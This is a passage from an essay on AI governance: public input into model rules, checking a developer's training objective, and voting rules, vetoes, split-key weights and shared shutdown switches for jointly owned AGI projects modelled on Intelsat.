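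It is less clear whether real owners would accept this in advance. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each owner, less than half a cake. Both owners can expect to gain only because at least one is overconfident, and an owner who suspects this of itself has a good reason to refuse. A government with poor forecasters would also be agreeing to steadily lose influence to one with better data.

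Owners could also lie about their beliefs. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each owner knows what the others believe. An owner whose weight has fallen may also break the agreement, a danger that Critch and Russell acknowledge. A government with a weight of only 0.06 has little reason to keep supplying chips or money. The owners could set a floor, such as 0.25, below which nobody's weight can fall. Each owner would expect to benefit somewhat less, but the agreement would be more likely to survive a run of bad predictions.

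Critch did this work to make joint ownership attractive enough that countries would share a powerful system instead of racing to build rival ones. An agreement that lasts probably serves that purpose better than one that is optimal only in theory.

### Asking the public

Developers have also asked people what rules a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them.

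The researchers grouped participants by their voting patterns, which produced two groups, and scored each rule by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A rule with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other would score 0.19, while one with 75% support in both would score 0.56. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a rule that one group backed unanimously needed more than 72% support in the other.

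Huang and colleagues trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused.

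*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly true, because under the scoring either of the two groups could block a rule. But people whose views don't show up as a separate group have no such protection. If 3% of participants shared a religious objection to some rule, they would probably be counted as part of one of the two larger groups.

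The researchers made many of the important choices themselves. They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles, and cut the full list to 275 by removing duplicates, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant. They removed, for example, a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training on a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. They set the cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.

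OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a trial with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's model specification, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

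That average has the same weakness as a pooled reward. It could mean that everyone agreed with the specification on four questions out of five, or that a fifth of the participants nearly always disagreed with it. OpenAI said it would study disagreements among participants in later research.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, reports that the update covered guidelines on political content. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its most fundamental rules. The trial changed the text of the specification, but OpenAI published no comparison of models trained before and after the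 change.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for keeping the decision. Participants considered each prompt on its own, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if millions of people used a permissive rule for political manipulation. But a company can use the same argument to reject any change that would cost it money, and the participants had no way to appeal.

### Who chooses the groups and the rule?

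All these methods leave the controlling party to decide whose preferences count, and small choices can reverse the outcome. Suppose 95% of a majority group and 60% of a minority support one rule for a chatbot, while 75% and 80% support another. Collective Constitutional AI scores each rule by multiplying the groups' support rates, so the second rule wins by 0.60 to 0.57. If the developer divides the majority into two groups with identical opinions, the majority counts twice, and the first rule wins by 0.54 to 0.45. Collective Constitutional AI used a standard procedure to form its groups, which left less room for this kind of manipulation, but the developer also chooses the procedure.

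A developer that wants to favour itself can use any of these choices, or leave the questions it cares about out of the survey, so a fairer objective is weak protection against deliberate abuse. It is more useful against neglect. The developer of the college chatbot did not want to hide grants from poor students, and it could have helped them without giving up any power by checking its reward model's accuracy for each income group.

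An objective protects people better when the developer can't change it alone. A contract with a large customer could fix the groups, weights and penalty, and joint owners could require one another's consent to any change. Neither arrangement protects people much unless someone can check that the developer has kept to it.

### Checking the objective

An auditor would need the raters' comparisons, labelled with each rater's group, and the list of groups the developer fixed before training. Refitting the reward models takes far less computation than training a frontier model, so the auditor could repeat that step and check whether the scores match. The auditor would also need each group's weight, the penalty weight, the starting model and the zero point of each group's scores, since changing any of these can cancel the promised protection.

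The auditor must then confirm that the training run used these inputs. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and code before training, which would expose any later substitution. It would also need to keep a tamper-proof log of the run and show that the model customers use came from that run. But later training or a system prompt could undo the run's effects, so the audit has to cover everything between the reward model and the user. Outsiders with employee-level access, like METR's staff at Anthropic, could do much of this checking without making raters' opinions public.

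Testing the finished model is easier. In the 70/30 example, a MaxMin model gives A half the time, so it would give A 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. But the tester must already know what each group wanted, and most promises are vaguer than "half the time". Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well their model followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (February 2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows its individual principles.

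Behavioural tests can also miss a selective breach. A developer could use the promised objective for the topics that testers usually ask about and a pooled reward for everything else. Testers would have to guess which topics were neglected, whereas an auditor with the training records could look for them there.

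## Voting rules and vetoes in jointly owned AI projects

A country that owned part of an AI project could demand those training records as a condition of joining. The project's voting rules would determine whether it could also stop a training run. The precedent for such a project that researchers have examined in most detail comes from satellites.

### Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build such a network alone, and COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 act of Congress, raised $200 million from investors. But the US government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have worked against that. It also needed other countries to accept ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. Forethought's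 *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the deal that followed.

In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat, an international communications satellite system. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%. New members could receive at most 17% together, so the US share never fell below 50.5% and the United States could settle ordinary matters alone.

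For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so some European votes were always necessary. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. European countries could therefore delay these decisions, but they couldn't prevent them if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States. Most decisions were unanimous, perhaps because the members compromised or because the smaller ones saw no point in voting against the United States.

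The other members got satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to the project's inventions and technical data. They could own their ground stations, and their companies could win contracts if they were competitive on price and quality. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough.

They also got a promise to renegotiate, which proved valuable. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the US vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. The new agreements also included a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which gave members an alternative to Intelsat.

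Weighted voting among allies can work. Intelsat used it and achieved global coverage in 1969, five years after the first agreements. But nobody could have used a telephone satellite to take over another member's government, and the United States gave up its majority when it had fairly little to lose by doing so.

### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a similar organisation for AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The organisation would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and doesn't plan to develop the idea further. But he gives specific voting rules, so we can work out who would have power.

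The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out, despite its importance in chipmaking, so that China is more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to train models, using perhaps three to ten times the computing power they would otherwise have used.

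The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for this split on the grounds that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions may achieve most of what an international project is for, and that the United States is more likely to join if it can run the project day to day.

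### How much power a vote gives

A member with 6% of the votes doesn't necessarily have 6% of the power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote makes the difference. To calculate it, list every group of members that could pass a decision. A member is decisive in a group if the decision would fail without it. If member $i$ is decisive in $s_i$ groups, its index is

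$$B_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

Suppose for simplicity that the founders hold all the votes, and that the United States has 52% and each of the other eight has 6%. Under simple majority, the United States can pass any proposal alone, and nothing can pass without it. Its index is therefore 100%, and the other eight have no power despite holding 48% of the votes.

On a major decision, the United States and any three other founders have enough votes, with 70%, but six founders must agree, so the United States needs five others. It can be joined by exactly five of the other eight in 56 ways, six in 28 ways, seven in 8 ways and all eight in 1 way, which makes 93 winning groups. The United States is decisive in all of them. Each of the other founders, such as Japan, is decisive only when exactly four of the remaining seven join it and the United States, which can happen in 35 ways. There are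 therefore $93 + 8 \times 35 = 373$ decisive positions, of which the United States has 93, or about 25%, and each of the others has 35, or about 9.4%.

| Rule | US index | Index of each other founder | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | The US |
| Two thirds of votes | 57% | 5.4% | The US, or any six others |
| Two thirds of votes and of founders | 25% | 9.4% | The US, or any four others |
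| Two thirds of founders | 11% | 11% | Any four founders |

MacAskill also wrote a draft treaty that requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the founders' condition. In this simplified case, the omission raises the US index from 25% to 57%.

The omission could matter even more with the ownership shares he actually proposes, because the treaty's rule on which shares to count could decide between US control and near-unanimity. Suppose companies buy the whole 23% that is for sale. If the project counts only shares that can vote, the United States holds 52 of at most 77, or at least 67.5%, and can make every major decision alone. If the project counts all shares, the nine founders together hold 67%, which is barely enough. Assuming the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes, any of them could then block a decision unless countries outside the group made up the difference.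 With the founders' condition, the United States would need five others under either way of counting.

The index also treats every combination of members as equally likely, although some countries usually vote together. If the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always followed the United States, the United States would need only one more founder to pass a major decision. The other four founders, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have just enough votes together to block one, so the United States would have good reason to try to win one of them over. The eight smaller founders have 75% of the index between them, but they can't pass anything without the United States, so their power is mostly the power to block decisions.

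### Which decisions to reserve

A reserved matter is a decision that needs more than an ordinary majority, so a minority can block it. In the simplified case, the United States has all the power over ordinary decisions and about a quarter of the power over reserved ones. The list of reserved matters therefore affects the smaller founders more than a few extra percentage points of ownership would.

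Forethought's list of reserved decisions doesn't include the project's own training runs, so the United States could start one with its own votes. A safety policy, which might set conditions for training, would need a two-thirds vote of the members. But training is when someone could slant a model or give it a hidden loyalty. If every run were reserved, four smaller founders could block one or demand something in return for approving it, which is the hold-out problem again. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve only the largest runs, so that members voted a few times a year.

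The draft treaty leaves a similar gap for training outside the project. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of more than $10^{27}$ calculations, and would have to show that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The treaty doesn't list these approvals as major decisions, so the United States could approve an American company's run and refuse a Japanese company's.

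The default when no vote passes matters as much as the size of the majority required. If a training run needs two-thirds approval to start, four smaller founders can block it, but if it takes a two-thirds vote to stop a run, the United States can keep it going even if all eight other founders vote to stop it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes requiring developers to win the support of a supermajority of an expert board before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal deployment and before a model gets new permissions. They would also need the board's approval to resume after a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse designed these checkpoints for a project run by the US government alone, but joint owners could adopt them.

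MacAskill does reserve the fundamental parts of the model specification, which his draft treaty says should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. But the treaty doesn't specify who decides whether a change is fundamental. If an ordinary majority decides, the United States would control that decision. The United States could also leave the specification unchanged and alter the raters' instructions or the rewards. The smaller founders would therefore also need a veto over the training objective, and enough access to check that the developers used it.

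Release is a reserved decision, so four smaller founders could block a model they considered dangerous, but the United States could also block one that the others had paid for. A US veto would be less worrying if the United States also had to stop using the model, but the proposal doesn't make clear whether "deployment decisions" include internal deployment. If they don't, the United States could veto a release and use its 52% to keep the model for itself. A simple remedy would be a rule that no member may use a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, unless the others can use or inspect it too.

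The project could publish a model's weights only by a major decision. That seems right, since nobody can undo it.

Keeping out a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules would also be a major decision, which makes it hard for any one founder to exclude a rival such as China. But a country that joined later wouldn't become a founder, so even if it bought all of the 23% for sale, it would never count towards the six founders whose agreement is needed.

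For countries outside the project, the important vote is on whether they are in good standing, since that determines their access to its models and their share of its profits. This is also a major decision, but the draft doesn't specify whether countries have good standing by default. If it takes a two-thirds vote to remove that status, most countries are fairly safe, but if it takes two thirds to grant it, the United States can withhold it from anyone.

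### Split weights and shared shutdown

A veto gives its holder little protection if the country hosting the project can ignore it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives the example of the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that the United States and Britain would continue to cooperate fully after the war unless both chose to stop, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop. A formal treaty would be somewhat stronger, but Congress can override it with a later statute, and the other countries would then have no remedy in American courts.

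MacAskill therefore wants physical safeguards as well. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model's weights and split the decryption key among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. His method makes the key the point where a curve crosses an axis and gives each founder a different point on the curve. With a suitable curve, any six points are enough to reconstruct it, while five reveal nothing about the key.

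This arrangement gives the United States one share of nine rather than 52%. It would need five other founders to unlock the weights, and any six others could unlock them without it. The United States would probably insist that its share always be required, which would restore its veto.

The greater weakness is that a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Whoever controls the machines might copy the decrypted weights, and the other founders' shares would then be useless. Special chips can make copying harder by decrypting data only inside a protected area, but the host country would have the chips and could spend years looking for a flaw.

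MacAskill would also put half of the project's computing power outside the United States. If the United States took over the half on its territory, a training run that would have taken three months on all the machines would take about six. The country would probably also keep many of the engineers, who could train a new model even if the old one stayed locked.

The leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could do this alone. If each of the nine leaders had a 2% chance per year of stopping the project by mistake or to win a concession, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one such stop each year would be about 17%.

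Bostrom suggests a version in which each country would regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six or more countries could stop the machines by staying silent. Because the machines stop when messages don't arrive, the host couldn't defeat the system just by cutting the cable, but it could still try to replace the equipment that checks the messages.

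In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building the check into the chips, so that a large training run couldn't begin until every party had approved it. This check would be harder to remove, but the necessary chips will take time to develop.

A remote switch also conflicts with security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres disconnected from outside networks to protect the weights from theft, and notes that this rules out remote shutdown. In that plan, the president would have to order someone inside to stop the run. Partner countries could station their own staff beside a physical switch, but the host's police could remove them.

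These safeguards probably couldn't stop a determined host permanently, but they could delay it by weeks or months and make a betrayal obvious. That is useful if the other countries can respond, for example by refusing to supply or service chipmaking machines while the host still needs them.

### Other ways to share control

Bostrom would rely on company shares instead of a treaty between governments. People and governments worldwide could invest in one or more AI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign investors to sell. Bostrom thinks the present industry roughly resembles this arrangement, so it could be set up faster than a new international organisation.

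One advantage is that the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this. But compensation would not restore the influence of a government that had bought shares to affect how a company trained its AI. Bostrom himself describes how the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded the tribe $100 million, which it has refused because it wants the land.

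Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held the 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held 1-vote shares, the founders could outvote them with 0.1% of the company. He hopes that votes as well as profits will be widely spread, but someone would have to persuade the current controllers to give up their votes. Commenters on the paper objected that its proposal would also legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors.

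Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies, modelled partly on the F-35 fighter jet programme. Allies would share the cost and receive some access. The United States would consult them but make the decisions, because Belfield doubts it would accept a system in which others could outvote it. Allies could still withdraw, so the United States would need to keep most of them reasonably satisfied.

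The allies' threat to leave is strongest at the beginning. Once they have paid for the data centres and supplied the equipment, all of it is in the United States, and a country that leaves takes very little with it. Belfield ranks the partnership above private companies and a purely national project on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The ranking for misuse seems too high if allies can't block anything and lose their leverage as the project succeeds.

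In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, any member of the technical staff or the president could briefly halt a training run. An act of Congress would give the board binding authority, but only over technical safety. No other country would have a vote. The plan has many ways to stop a dangerous model but few to stop a safe one that serves only the people in charge, because Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the report's scope.

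| Project | Who holds control | Who can block a major decision | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US, with 52% of votes | The US, or any four other founders | The draft treaty doesn't say |
| Open global investment | Holders of most votes and the board, under the host's laws | The host government, or the main voters | By selling its shares |
| US-led allied partnership | The US government | The US government | By withdrawing its support |
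| Centralised US project | The US government, with an expert board | A large enough minority of the board, or the president | It has no foreign members |

MacAskill's draft treaty has no exit rule, which could cause trouble. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can generally leave such a treaty only if the other parties agree, the parties originally meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In the last two cases, the country must give at least 12 months' notice, which is a very long time in AI development.

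A country that left the project and didn't train frontier models might still count as in good standing. It would then keep cheap access to some of the project's models and a small share of the profits, but the draft doesn't provide for returning its investment. A fairer rule would refund part of that investment and guarantee access to the models the country helped pay for.

### What middle powers can bargain with

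MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies that can't build a leading AI system alone should form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, as European governments did over Intelsat. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or stop their citizens from working on it.

US allies could also threaten to build their own system. Belfield describes a joint project without the United States, combining chipmaking in the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. MacAskill thinks that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, roughly ten times the amount in those proposals. Japan and South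 Korea also depend on American military protection, so they are unlikely to join a project that Washington opposes. Belfield considers a project without the United States clearly second best, but allies could use even a weak alternative to get better terms.

The allies should probably use their leverage to win vetoes at the start rather than a promise of better terms later. MacAskill's draft, like Intelsat's, is an interim agreement, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could expect to negotiate from a stronger position later. AI could instead weaken their position over time. If the project's models helped the United States to make its own chipmaking machines, the Netherlands would have much less to offer by the time talks began. The first treaty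 could instead reduce the US share automatically on a fixed date. The United States could still break that promise, but the allies wouldn't have to negotiate the reduction again from a weaker position.

Some proposals involve much less than joint ownership. Bostrom cites a 2024 United Nations report that recommended an international scientific panel, programmes to help countries build expertise, and ways to coordinate policy. Another proposal, from Forethought's series, is for the United States to pause frontier development for a month once AI passes certain thresholds, and to convene other countries to draft treaties. This would let middle powers be heard at a critical moment. But Intelsat's small group of allies took two years to reach even interim agreements, so a month looks far too short.

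### One project or several?

The best reason to combine frontier development in one project is that the project could slow down. A developer whose closest rival is four months behind can pause for only about four months before it loses its lead, while a project with no close rivals could pause for as long as its members agreed. MacAskill thinks that even a few months could be extremely valuable if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. He accepts that the project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks that more control over how it arrives is worth it. The members would also have fewer sets of model weights to protect from theft.

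A single project leaves customers with no other supplier and removes the rivals who might help resist a seizure of power. MacAskill prefers a coalition to a purely national project because its members would fear one another and demand checks. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. This argument is sound for decisions the coalition makes together, but it is less reassuring about the leader of the host country, who would have the staff and half the computing power.

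A veto works only if the other members notice a problem and the host respects their decision, whereas a rival developer keeps its own models, staff and data centres whatever the host does. However, the leading American rivals are all subject to the same government, so foreign partners with real vetoes could protect people better against an American president than three American companies could. A jointly owned project therefore looks better than a purely American one, but not clearly better than independent developers in several countries.

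Suppose that merging AI developers into one project would cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 8% to 5% by making it easier to slow down. If an accident and a seizure of power would be equally bad, merging is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a seizure by less than three percentage points. The increase might be one point if the host cannot ignore the other members' vetoes, and five if it can. Nobody knows the true figures, but physical safeguards that enforce the vetoes could easily determine whether merging is safer.

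Countries could also keep several developers and limit only the most dangerous work. MacAskill's draft treaty partly does this by allowing approved training outside the project if the resulting models can't do much to automate AI research. Customers would still have a choice of suppliers, and independent models could be used to check the project's models. The independent models would fall further behind if the project used AI to speed up its research, so they would protect customers better than they would protect governments.

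A common limit on every developer, including any joint project, would avoid that problem, but each country would need to know that the others were obeying it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the US government to fund ways to check, such as monitoring data centres' energy use, looking for hidden data centres from a distance and building controls into chips. If inspectors could verify the limit, countries could slow down together without giving any one of them 52% of the votes.
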